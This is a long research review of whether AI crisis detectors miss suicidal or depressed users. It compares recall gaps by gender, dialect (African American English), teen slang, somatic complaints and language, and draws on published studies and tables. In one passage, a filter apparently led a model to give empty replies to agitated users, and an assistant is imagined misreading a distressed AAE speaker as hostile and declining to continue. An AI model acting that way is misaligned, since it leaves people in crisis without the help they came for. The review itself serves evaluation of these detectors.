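Classifiers' difficulty with men's emotions is a reason to suspect a detection gap but doesn't establish one. Smirnov and colleagues asked models only whether a post was positive, negative or neutral. A model could call a man's lonely post neutral and still recognise a statement that he wants to die. A detection gap is more likely when a man implies his distress without making such a statement. Even a modest gap would matter because many more men than women die by suicide.

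Very few tests compare recall for men and women at the same risk of suicide. Grimland and colleagues came close, since they had users' gender and a model that predicted explicit ideation, but they published only the overall recall, 48.4%.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) reported recall by gender in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, though for depression rather than suicide risk. They used transcripts of clinical interviews with 186 people, 42 of whom scored as depressed on a questionnaire. Mental-RoBERTa, a small model trained on mental health text, identified 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women.

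GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, did better. With one labelled example in its instructions, it identified 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women. With three examples, it identified 73% of the men and 71% of the women, so the gap disappeared. There were only 19 depressed men and 23 depressed women, so the seven-point gap is equivalent to missing one or two more men.

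GPT-4o-mini also raised more false alarms for men. The published scores imply that, when given one example, it wrongly flagged about 36% of men and 23% of women without depression. Lowering the threshold for men would raise their already high rate further. However, some of the men counted as false alarms might have been flagged correctly, if the questionnaire missed men whose depression showed in their outward behavior.

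Several other studies change only the stated gender in a text. *HALF* (2025) does this with posts about suicide risk, after removing clues to who wrote them. This method can show whether a model treats "a man" and "a woman" differently, but it removes any difference in how men and women write. Results from related tasks are mixed. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), changing the gender in image captions did not significantly change how often six models detected suffering. But *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) found that models were less likely to identify abuse when the perpetrator was a woman, with odds about half as high for one OpenAI model.

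Some models perform worse on women than on men. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) describes social media classifiers for anorexia that missed women many times more often than men. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) reports better predictions for men, who made up 92% of the patients, though that model used health records. A detector's gender gap may therefore depend on the condition and the training data as well as on how men write.

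Evidence on non-binary users is even thinner. TalkLife lets users list their gender as non-binary, but Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts from these users to analyse. Grimland's and Junias's teams compared only men and women. None of these studies measured recall for non-binary people, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis detector would miss non-binary users.

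## Do dialect, race and slang change what a classifier detects?

A text-only classifier receives a user's words but no record of their race. Those words may be in a dialect, include slang, or both, and race doesn't reliably predict either. Many Black Americans write in General American English, the variety most common in US media and universities, and some people who write in African American English (AAE) are not Black. Slang is vocabulary and can change within months, whereas a dialect also has its own grammar.

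AAE, which some researchers call AAVE, follows consistent rules. Three of them appear in these examples from Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*:

- "I be out every Friday." The unchanging "be" marks something that happens regularly.
- "She done left already." Here "done" marks a completed action.
- "She a nurse." A speaker can leave out "is" or "are".

Someone who writes "I be tired" therefore means that they are often tired, not that they are tired right now. A classifier that treated this as a mistake for "I am tired" would miss the evidence that the problem is lasting.

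Language models can do worse with AAE even when the subject is unrelated to emotion. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same test questions in standard English and in AAE. All seven were less accurate in AAE in every subject area. GPT-4 Turbo answered 85% of social science questions correctly in standard English and 71% in AAE. A language model translated the questions, so translation errors may explain some of the drop, although AAE speakers rated a sample of the translations as realistic. The models tested are also old now.

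### Depression in Black and White users' posts

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) did most to raise the question of race, although it compared racial groups and did not study suicide or dialect. The researchers recruited 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half White, and matched the two groups by age and gender. Participants completed a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. Any racial gap in this study would come from people's own words, whereas gaps in health records partly reflect what clinicians wrote down.

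Rai and colleagues found that White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants did not. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' use did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. This fits Aguirre and colleagues' earlier results from Twitter.

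The researchers also used software to group words that tend to appear together into topics. In the whole sample, 23 topics expressing negative emotion were associated with depression. Five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression in White participants but not in Black participants. Losing these signals is worrying because feeling cut off from others is also an indirect sign of suicide risk. The other 18 associations did not differ significantly by race, so the study doesn't show that negative language is uninformative for Black users in general.

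Rai and colleagues then trained one model on White participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text from Black participants, and tested each model on both groups. The table shows the correlation between the models' predictions and participants' questionnaire scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
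|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation) when the researchers trained and tested on White participants, but less than 2% for Black participants with either model. Even the best result is far too weak for identifying individuals. A second pair of models, which used the neural network BERT to represent the text, produced the same pattern.

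If Black participants only expressed depression in different words, training on their posts should have helped, because the model could have learned those words. The model may have had too few people to learn from, with only 434 in each group. But that can't be the whole explanation unless the signs of depression vary more among Black users, because training on the same number of White participants gave a much stronger result.

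Gupta, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, reports other explanations from Rai and outside experts. Black users may disclose less about their feelings on a public site, or their depression may show more in tone, body language or rate of speech than in writing. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, said that the questionnaire may not measure depression well in some groups, such as Black men. However, men made up only 24% of the sample, so a problem confined to Black men could explain only part of the result.

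These explanations have different consequences for an AI assistant. If the problem is reluctance to post in public, the gap might shrink in a private chat. If users express depression in ways that current models don't recognise, the gap would persist there. If the questionnaire is wrong, the models may have been more accurate than they scored. Rai told Gupta that researchers need to repeat the study outside a public space.

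### Black participants in clinical interviews

Clinical interviews provide a small test in a more private setting, where people are answering questions. In the interviews Junias and colleagues studied, GPT-4o-mini had a smaller gender gap than Mental-RoBERTa, the older neural network.

The results by race showed a less clear pattern. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of depressed people the model correctly identified and the share of people without depression it correctly cleared. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

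| Group | Depressed participants | Recall, Mental-RoBERTa | Balanced accuracy, Mental-RoBERTa | Balanced accuracy, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 21 | 71% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Mental-RoBERTa missed every depressed Hispanic participant and more than half of the depressed African American participants. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate for both groups but less accurate for White participants, and its accuracy was highest for African Americans. Junias and colleagues do not give its recall for each racial group, but their fairness score implies a 26-point difference in recall between African American and White participants, probably in African Americans' favour given the balanced accuracy. There were nine depressed African American participants, so 26 points is about two people.

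This result fits poorly with the idea that depression doesn't show in Black people's language. It fits better with the suggestion that public posts are a poor place to look for it, since the interviewees were answering questions about themselves. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and nine people are too few to establish which explanation is right.

The team also tried to remove the gaps. One method retrained Mental-RoBERTa to prioritise whichever group it performed worst on. Recall rose from 46% to 74% for African American participants and from 0% to 88% for Hispanic participants, but fell from 71% to 63% for White participants. Another method, which penalised differences between groups, raised recall to at least 98% for every group. The published scores imply that it did so by flagging nearly everybody, including about 85% of the people who were not depressed.

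The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini added instructions to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. With one labelled example, the gender gap in recall was 3 points with these instructions and 7 without them. The instructions made no consistent difference to the racial gaps.

### When a model reads AAE as anger

A comparison by race doesn't show whether dialect causes the errors, and neither do the race swaps in the ChatGPT Health study. Dorn and colleagues tested the effect of dialect more directly by comparing tweets with many and few features of African American English (AAE).

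The researchers started with 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They used software to score each tweet for features of AAE, such as the unchanging "be", dropped verbs and regional slang. They then chose 875 of the tweets, about half of them dense in AAE, and had people label the emotions in them. For the AAE-dense tweets, they used only in-group labels, from three African American annotators fluent in AAE. For the other tweets, which they treated as General American English, they used labels from annotators of all backgrounds.

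Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American English (AAE). GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate for anger averaged only 12%, but it was 2.8 times as high for AAE as for General American English. An emotion counted as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05. A stricter threshold would have reduced both of SpanEmo's rates, but not necessarily the gap between them.

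Swearing seems to be part of the reason. Features of AAE that involve profanity influenced the models' labels more than the in-group annotators' labels. Annotators who didn't speak AAE made a similar mistake. Dorn and colleagues also cite earlier research on the phrase "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but African Americans often use as friendly banter.

More varied training text helped only a little. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on oral histories and other community writing, still wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in African American English.

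Missing sadness is closer to missing a crisis than falsely detecting anger is. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in AAE tweets as in other tweets, and the other three leading models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. This finding is less certain than the one about anger. In-group annotators tended to see more emotion in all the tweets, so a model would miss more of what they labelled even if dialect made no difference. The same tendency would make false anger less common in AAE tweets, because annotators would label more of them as angry. In-group annotators also agreed well about anger, with a kappa of 0.71, but they disagreed sharply about sadness in 26 of the 406 AAE-dense tweets. A single person had labelled about a quarter of those tweets.

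A user might write in AAE, with a swear word, that they are worn out and everyone can manage without them. If the classifier detects anger but misses the sadness, the assistant may treat the message as hostile. It might try to calm the user down or decline to continue, without ever mentioning a helpline. The filter that apparently caused Claude Fable 5's empty replies to agitated users had roughly this fault.

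It is still an inference that a model that falsely detects anger will also miss a crisis. Dorn and colleagues measured emotions in ordinary tweets, not suicide risk, and a crisis detector doesn't need to sort messages by emotion. A model can also detect both anger and sadness in the same message. A detector that treats agitation as a warning sign might instead raise more false alarms about people who write in AAE. None of these studies measured recall for AAE speakers at risk of suicide, so the size of any detection gap is unknown.

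A direct test would need matched pairs of messages, one in AAE and one in General American English, with the same level of risk. A chatbot could write the AAE versions quickly, but it might add stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by AAE speakers, and found that the models' text repeated stereotypes about African Americans. If a detector scored the two messages in such a pair differently, researchers couldn't tell whether the dialect or the stereotype caused the difference.

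### Can detectors keep up with teenagers' slang?

For slang, researchers have measured recall on real private writing. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used data from an app that recorded what consenting teenagers typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants aged 13 to 18 who were at elevated risk of suicide. Only 749 entries (0.44%) were about suicide or self-harm.

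The team built a list of words and phrases that included teenagers' slang and abbreviations, then compared it with GPT-4o mini and two existing lists. The youth list and GPT-4o mini each caught 86% of the relevant entries. The youth list was more precise: 57% of its flags were correct, compared with 36% for GPT-4o mini, which meant roughly 490 false flags for the list and 1,150 for the model. The two existing lists, which were not designed for young people, did worse overall than either.

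An 86% recall is reassuring about slang the researchers knew. Recall was measured per entry and could be higher per person, because a detector may need to catch only one of a teenager's messages to offer help. But the staff could label only what they understood, so a term none of them knew would not have counted as a miss. A word list also goes out of date unless someone updates it, and a language model may not know terms that spread after its training.

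The list did worse with a younger, lower-risk group aged 8 to 16, where its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Only 34 of this group's 54,221 entries were about suicide or self-harm, and that rarity alone makes a larger share of flags false.

Many of the entries that concerned suicide were not disclosures. Bloom and colleagues read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one set of participants and judged 4,399 truly related to suicide or self-harm. They estimated that about 20% of these were jokes or exaggeration, and that 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rest included passive thoughts, past episodes, concern for friends and insults.

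A company could cut its false alarms by training a detector to ignore jokes. Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, tested whether a small language model could separate users' disclosures about themselves from talk about other people and from humour or exaggeration. The test used private Instagram conversations donated by people aged 13 to 21. The model's accuracy was 89% on single messages and 91% on longer stretches of conversation.

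Those figures combine every kind of error, so they don't show how many sincere disclosures the model misclassified as jokes. Researchers also decided which messages counted as jokes, and some people joke about things they mean. The risk of missing sincere disclosures may differ by gender. Qadir and colleagues found that male participants tended to use exaggerated or joking language about self-harm, while non-binary participants more often described their own experiences. A detector that discounted humour would therefore discount more of what boys and young men write, and if some of their jokes were sincere, it would miss more of those who were in distress.

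Evidence about slang that models do not know is weaker. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes a small test by Alice, a company that sells AI safety services. Alice gave three unnamed chatbots prompts in youth slang covering eight kinds of risk, only some of which involved self-harm. The chatbots handled plain distress better than disguised risk. One repeatedly treated worrying messages as ordinary requests, while the other two recognised most of the self-harm risks in the published examples. The test used few prompts, and Alice benefits from finding problems, so the results can't establish how often chatbots miss risk expressed in slang.

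In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) ran a larger test of whether models understand slang. They collected 100 expressions used by children born since 2010 and asked children aged 11 to 14, parents, professional moderators and four AI models what each one meant and whether it could be harmful. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery, depending on the conversation.

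| Group | Recognised possible harm |
|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 92% |
| Claude | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 38% |
| Professional moderators | 38% |
| Gemini | 36% |
| Parents | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 33% |

Most of the harms were bullying or manipulation by other people, so these figures don't measure recall for users' own distress. The models were early ones and saw each expression without a surrounding conversation. The correct answers also came from young people's interpretations, which gave the children an advantage. Even so, the moderators' score suggests that when a system sends flagged messages to human reviewers, a reviewer who doesn't know a teenager's slang may dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm.

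## What happens when distress is described as a bodily complaint?

Some users in distress mention only physical symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, a tight chest or constant tiredness. This is called somatic expression. These users are not necessarily concealing anything, as they may think of the problem as physical, and it may be partly physical.

### Why distress comes out as pain or tiredness

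One reason people describe distress as a bodily complaint is that depression affects the body. Doctors diagnose it from both psychological and bodily symptoms, as the review *Depression among Asian Americans* notes. *PSYCHE* (2025), which describes a simulated psychiatric patient for testing chatbots, states that 97% of depressed patients report low energy, and that many of them tell their family doctor they feel "sick" and avoid the word "depressed". Someone who mentions only exhaustion may be reporting the symptom they notice most.

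Stigma is another reason. Physical terms let people ask for help without others labelling them mentally ill, which is the most widely accepted explanation for somatic expression in East Asia according to Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*

People also adjust their complaints to what they expect a doctor to treat. In 1982, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman published a study of 100 patients in Changsha, China, who had been diagnosed with neurasthenia, a condition centred on fatigue, poor sleep and pain. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) recount in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”* that 87 of the 100 also met American criteria for some form of depression. Their main complaints were headaches (90%) and insomnia (78%), and only 9% reported a depressed mood. Neurasthenia was a common diagnosis in China at the time, so patients and doctors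 expected to talk about headaches and sleep.

### What patients say first, and what they say when asked

The most quoted comparison is *Do the Chinese somatize depression?* (Parker, Cheah and Roy, 2001), which studied 50 Malaysian Chinese and 50 White Australian outpatients with depression. Each patient named the main symptom that led them to see the psychiatrist, then completed a questionnaire about 39 symptoms. The first row below shows how many patients named a bodily symptom, and the other rows show how many reported each symptom on the questionnaire.

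| | Malaysian Chinese | White Australian |
|---|---|---|
| Came because of a bodily symptom | 60% | 13% |
| Insomnia | 84% | 86% |
| Fatigue | 92% | 98% |
| Body aches and pains | 64% | 64% |
| Chest pain | 62% | 33% |
| Depressed mood | 70% | 98% |
| Feeling helpless or hopeless | 36% | 94% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 84% | 54% |
| Thoughts of death | 40% | 76% |

The large gap in the first row mostly disappears when both groups answer the same questions about their bodies. Nearly all the Australians had fatigue and insomnia too, but few gave these as their reason for coming. The bigger differences on the questionnaire were in psychological symptoms, which the Malaysian patients reported less often, though 70% still said they had a depressed mood.

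The last two rows are hard to reconcile, since one would expect people with suicidal thoughts to have thoughts of death too. The translation may have changed what the questions meant. The Malaysian patients' depression was also somewhat more severe, by their psychiatrist's rating. But these figures give no reason to think that patients who come in with a bodily complaint are safer than those who come in feeling sad.

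The two groups also reached a psychiatrist by different routes. All the Australians were patients of one specialist, while the Malaysians came from a mental hospital's outpatient clinic and five primary care clinics, where a physical complaint may seem more fitting. This difference in setting could explain some of the gap in the first row.

A 2008 study by Andrew Ryder and colleagues compared 175 Chinese outpatients in Changsha with 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto. According to a summary by Dere and colleagues, the Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms in an open-ended interview and in a structured one, but not on a written questionnaire. The difference in the open-ended interview shrank markedly once the researchers accounted for the patients' demographics. Part of the cultural difference was associated with a habit of focusing more on outside events than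 on inner feelings.

Dere and colleagues then examined individual symptoms in the same patients' data. When patients explained in their own words why they had come, 56% of the Chinese group and 49% of the Canadian group mentioned a depressed mood, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 10% of each group mentioned pain. Kleinman had found very few patients reporting low mood at the same institution 25 years earlier, so the way people present depression can change a great deal in that time.

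Some bodily symptoms were more common among the Canadians. In the structured interview, 18% of them reported sleeping too much, compared with 6% of the Chinese patients, and 16% reported gaining weight, compared with 2%.

### Is the East somatic and the West psychological?

These results give little support to a simple contrast between cultures in how people experience depression. A 1999 study of 1,146 depressed patients in 14 countries found a similar balance of bodily and psychological symptoms everywhere, but the reasons patients gave for seeing a doctor varied. The share who gave only bodily symptoms ranged from 45% in Paris to 95% in Turkey, according to Parker and colleagues. Even in Paris, then, almost half of depressed patients did not mention their mood at first. Zaroff, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Somatic presentations of distress in China*, likewise report that studies using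 standardised measures find bodily symptoms no more common in people of Chinese descent than in people of European descent.

Patients who first mention a physical complaint can usually describe their mood when asked. Psychiatric Times describes a study of depressed Chinese American patients in primary care, 76% of whom gave a physical symptom as their chief complaint. None named depressed mood as their main problem, yet more than 90% reported it on a rating scale.

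One could also see the Western patients as the unusual ones. Both Parker's and Ryder's teams found larger and more consistent differences in psychological symptoms than in bodily ones. Dere and colleagues argue that researchers could just as reasonably study "Western psychologization", a tendency to emphasise the psychological side of depression. Researchers who call the other pattern "somatization" are assuming that sadness is the real illness and that tiredness hides it.

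Hopelessness set the Canadians apart, with 8.4% mentioning it unprompted compared with 1.1% of the Chinese patients. It was also one of the strongest signs of suicidal thoughts in the Israeli helpline chats. A crisis detector that relied on users to express hopelessness would have less evidence from people like the patients in Changsha, even though they mentioned feeling depressed as often as the Canadians did. The counts are small (about nine Canadians and two Chinese patients), and the researchers recorded only the first four problems each person named.

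All of these people had already seen a doctor, and Parker's and Ryder's patients had reached a psychiatric service. Dere and colleagues caution that patients may be more likely to play down or deny a depressed mood in general practice or in rural areas. The 1999 study also found that bodily complaints were more common at walk-in clinics, where patients had no regular doctor. An AI assistant is like a walk-in clinic in that way, though some users may be more open with software than with a stranger.

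### Do language models know the pattern?

Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce the clinical contrast. They told each model to consider a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India and choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14. Five were somatic, such as fatigue, and nine were psychological, such as worthlessness.

The model had to pick one, three or five symptoms, with or without an instruction to consider the person's culture. Across five models, that made 30 combinations in English, and the researchers ran each prompt 100 times. They also tried a sixth model, built for mental health, but it failed to produce valid answers.

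The score for each setting was the share of somatic choices for the three Asian nationalities minus the share for the three Western ones. If a model chose somatic symptoms 40% of the time for the Asian personas and 35% for the Western ones, its score would be 0.05. A positive score matched the clinical pattern, and only 3 of the 30 settings had one. When the models could pick three or five symptoms, the scores were usually slightly above or below zero.

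Writing the prompts for the Asian personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi moved the score in the expected direction in 15 of the 30 settings. The improvement was statistically significant for only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o's scores got worse.

The models mostly chose the same few symptoms whatever nationality the prompt named. In English, they picked fatigue 62% of the times they could have, and depressed mood 59%. They picked sleep disturbance only 15% of the time, although about 85% of both groups in Parker's study had insomnia. They almost never chose suicidal ideas, possibly because their safety training discourages them from raising the subject. When the prompt named no nationality, their choices looked no more Western than Asian.

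The "3 of 30" result reflects which symptoms the models associate with depression in different countries, and is not a detection rate. The models chose symptoms for an imaginary person whom the prompt had already described as depressed, whereas a crisis detector has to work out from a real person's words whether anything is wrong. A model could fail this test yet still notice that a tired, sleepless user was struggling. The models often chose fatigue, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that they connect at least one bodily complaint with depression. The five models are also old, and four of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

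A high score might not even be desirable. Sakai and colleagues suggest that mental health chatbots could emphasise somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological ones for users from Western countries. That adjustment could easily mislead, because many patients in Changsha volunteered a depressed mood and many in Paris did not. An assistant that took both kinds of complaint seriously from everyone would not need to guess where a user was from.

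### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured whether crisis detectors identify at-risk people who describe only bodily complaints. The closest work covers related problems. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* covers subtle and metaphorical expressions of despair, but these are still about the user's thoughts and feelings. Jin and colleagues included muscle pain, numbness and unexplained physical symptoms among the labels in their Chinese dataset. This gives developers some data for training a model to recognise such complaints, but the labels mark symptoms of mental disorders, not suicide risk.

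*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) is closer to the situation of a user with a health question. It lists errors by an AI that did not look further into suicide risk after a patient reported feeling "flat or pointless", and by another that asked only one question about suicidal thoughts and did not cover other core symptoms of depression. These examples show that an AI can fail to follow up in a medical conversation, but not how often it does. They also don't show what happens when the complaint is purely physical, because one patient had hinted at their mood and the other had been asked about suicide.

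The evidence on human doctors has a similar gap. *Beyond the medical file*, a review of research on depression in primary care, notes that physical complaints might make depression harder to diagnose, but that most studies suggesting this did not examine the effect on treatment outcomes.

### A conversation about sleep

Suppose a user writes that for the past month they have woken at three every morning, felt tightness in their chest and been exhausted by noon. They ask whether a magnesium supplement would help.

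An assistant will probably treat this as a medical question, and at first it should. Chest tightness can come from the heart or lungs, so the reply needs to ask about pain and breathlessness and explain when to get urgent care. An assistant that went straight to the user's feelings could delay treatment for a heart problem. After covering urgent symptoms, the assistant might discuss caffeine, bedtimes and the evidence on magnesium. All of this could be accurate, but the assistant would still not have asked how the user was feeling. The risk of missing distress in this way is probably greatest in products built for health questions, such as ChatGPT Health.

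A separate classifier would probably give the message a low score, because it resembles none of the usual examples of suicidal writing. That score would be reasonable, since the message contains no evidence of suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist who had only those three sentences couldn't tell whether the user had any. Better training data would not solve this, because the information isn't in the text and the assistant has to ask for it.

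Early waking and exhaustion that last a month justify one light question, such as whether anything has been weighing on the user lately. The case for asking is stronger if a doctor has found no physical cause, if the user mentions a bereavement or has stopped seeing friends, or if the complaint is a known idiom of distress in the user's culture. If the answer suggests despair, the assistant should ask directly about thoughts of suicide. The simulated patient in *PSYCHE* revealed a past attempt and a current plan only after a direct question. Its designers built it to behave as psychiatrists expect, so its behavior is better evidence of clinical experience than of what users tell chatbots.

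Asking is different from raising a crisis flag, because most people who write such a message are not suicidal. Unexplained physical symptoms are common. *Construction and verification of a predictive model for depression risk of patients* reports that 16–25% of primary care patients have them severely enough to meet the criteria for a disorder. Depression is less common, affecting about 5% of people in any 12 months according to the review *Large Language Models for Depression Detection*.

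If 20% of 10,000 users who describe this mix of complaints were depressed, four times that yearly figure, there would be 2,000 depressed users. If a quarter of those, or 500, had suicidal thoughts, a detector that flagged all 10,000 users would be wrong about 95% of them. If half of the depressed users had suicidal thoughts, closer to the rates among Parker's patients, it would still be wrong about 90%.

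Now suppose the assistant asks everyone about their mood, and 90% of the depressed users and 10% of the others report low mood. It would then ask 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 people about suicide. If users with suicidal thoughts report low mood as often as other depressed users do, this group would include 450 of the 500 users with suicidal thoughts, who would make up about 17% of it. The other 7,400 users would be asked only about their mood and would still get an answer about magnesium.

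The 90% is the most doubtful of these assumptions. It is close to the figure from the Chinese American patients, but those patients were filling in a rating scale at a clinic. Someone who came to a chatbot for advice about sleep may ignore the question or say they are fine.

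## Do crisis detectors work across languages and cultural idioms?

Most tests of how current assistants handle distress, including the one by Rein and colleagues, are in English, but users who write in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili rely on the same crisis detectors. A detector may process their language poorly, or it may process every word correctly and still miss distress that someone from the user's community would recognise. The second problem can also affect people who write in English but describe their distress in the idioms of their own culture.

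### What an idiom of distress tells a listener

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idiom of distress" in 1981, in a study of women in South India. He used it for ways of expressing suffering that other members of a culture recognise, especially when it is hard to state the problem openly. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of a trauma-related idiom in Namibia, contrasts idioms with psychiatric diagnoses. Psychiatrists intend a diagnosis to be technical and free of social context, while an idiom conveys that context and may bring less stigma.

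"Thinking too much" is one of the most widely reported idioms of distress. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use their term for it, *kufungisisa*, to describe both a symptom of emotional illness and its cause. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* cites a count of more than 130 studies that mention such idioms, and the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, lists them. An assistant could easily take "I think too much" as a request for tips on overthinking. The idiom covers many kinds of distress, so it is a reason to ask more questions but weak evidence of suicidal thoughts.

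*Ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") is an idiom of distress among people of Latin American descent, particularly from the Caribbean. An episode often follows a family upset, and the person may cry, shout or tremble. According to the DSM-5, suicidal behaviour is prominent in some episodes and absent in others.

Arabic-speaking refugees in Germany often talk about tiredness and "nerves". *From Formative Research to Cultural Adaptation* reports that all 20 people in one set of interviews listed fatigue as a typical symptom, and 19 listed nerves or agitation. A detector cannot identify which refugees are suicidal from complaints this common. Six of the 11 experts also interviewed for the study recommended raising the subject of suicide gradually. A therapist might first ask whether the person has felt they would be better off not waking up, then ask directly about suicidal thoughts and plans.

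People may also have good reasons to avoid saying that they are suicidal. *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* describes a model of four cultural influences on suicide risk, one of which covers shame and how acceptable a culture considers suicide. Attempting suicide is also illegal in 25 countries, according to *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (Schoene, Ortega and colleagues, 2024). A user in one of these countries might hint at suicidal thoughts to an assistant but never state them.

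In *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, Cork, Kaiser and White (2019) reviewed 29 papers that tried to use these idioms and found no consensus on the best way to do it. Most of the researchers had learned the idioms through interviews and other qualitative work, which is much slower than translating an English questionnaire.

### What literal translation loses

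A developer with a list of English warning phrases could translate it into other languages. Schoene and colleagues used software to translate 50 English words and phrases about suicidal ideation into 200 languages, then asked native speakers of five of those languages to check the translations.

Translation software would turn "suicide letter" into a grammatical German compound that Germans would rarely use, because they usually say *Abschiedsbrief*, "farewell letter". Translation also misses expressions that have no counterpart on the English list, such as a Danish phrase for dying that means "to put down the wooden clogs" and a Turkish one that means "to put up the horseshoes", neither of which mentions death.

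The first score in the table runs from 1 (no meaning kept) to 4 (all meaning kept). The last column gives the share of translated phrases that raters said people use when talking about suicidal thoughts.

| Language | Meaning kept | Used about suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3.74 | 86% |
| Catalan | 3.68 | 80% |
| Galician | 3.48 | 96% |
| German | 3.12 | 74% |
| Finnish | 2.80 | 48% |

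About half of the Finnish list would therefore be useless for finding people at risk. As few as two people rated each language, so the exact scores are rough. All five languages are European.

Translation can also make harmless phrases sound alarming. An embarrassed English speaker might wish the ground would swallow them up, which could sound like a wish to die if translated word for word. Even without translation, the same words can be sincere or exaggerated. *Ya no puedo más*, Spanish for "I can't take any more", might come from someone in despair or someone tired after a long shift.

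*The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts* (Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega, 2024) used 2,068 Spanish tweets that earlier researchers had found by searching for expressions of suicidal ideation. Annotators judged only 498 of them (24%) to be suicidal, so a detector that flagged every match would have been wrong roughly three quarters of the time.

Zevallos and colleagues translated the tweets into five other languages and trained classifiers on all six versions. The best model's F1 ranged from 83 out of 100 in Italian to 88 in English. But the Italian training examples were translations of tweets by Spanish speakers, so the classifier could not learn from them how Italians express despair. Its Italian score is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise despair in Italians' own words.

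### Calls to a helpline in Lebanon

Much better evidence comes from people seeking help in their own language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) examines calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. Callers spoke Levantine Arabic, which differs considerably from the formal Arabic of news and books. To protect their privacy, the helpline ran software that transcribed the recordings and removed names before the researchers received any text.

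During each call, an operator recorded answers to five questions from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview. The researchers turned these into two yes-or-no labels:

- **At risk:** the caller wished to be dead or had general thoughts of suicide.
- **High risk:** the caller had thought about a method, had some intention to act, or had a specific plan.

The final sample had 383 calls. Of the calls with enough information for each label, 52% were at risk and 30% were high risk. The team trained five large language models on the Arabic transcripts and, separately, on their English translations. The test set for the at-risk label had 75 calls, of which 39 were at risk. The test set for the high-risk label had 60 calls, of which 18 were high risk.

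The table gives each model's recall. AceGPT is a family of models with extra training in Arabic, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | At risk, Arabic | At risk, English | High risk, Arabic | High risk, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64% | 74% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64% | 79% | 44% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 77% | 56% | 89% |
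| AceGPT 8B | 72% | 77% | 33% | 78% |
| AceGPT 70B | 74% | 77% | 67% | 67% |

Translation raised recall in nine of the ten comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also rose in eight of the ten, so the models were not simply flagging more calls. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' much greater exposure to English in training may make up for what is lost in translation.

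The sample is too small to establish that translation is better. Llama found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in English translation, while the best Arabic result was 12 of 18, and the confidence intervals overlap (67–97% and 44–84%). Llama also raised six false alarms among the 42 other calls, compared with three for the best Arabic model. The team discarded 29 of 438 transcripts (7%) because their translations were faulty or incomplete, and a live system with that failure rate would need another way to check the affected conversations.

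These results are compatible with the problems with translated phrase lists, because a model reading a translated call of 900 words has plenty of context for working out what an odd phrase means, while a list provides no context.

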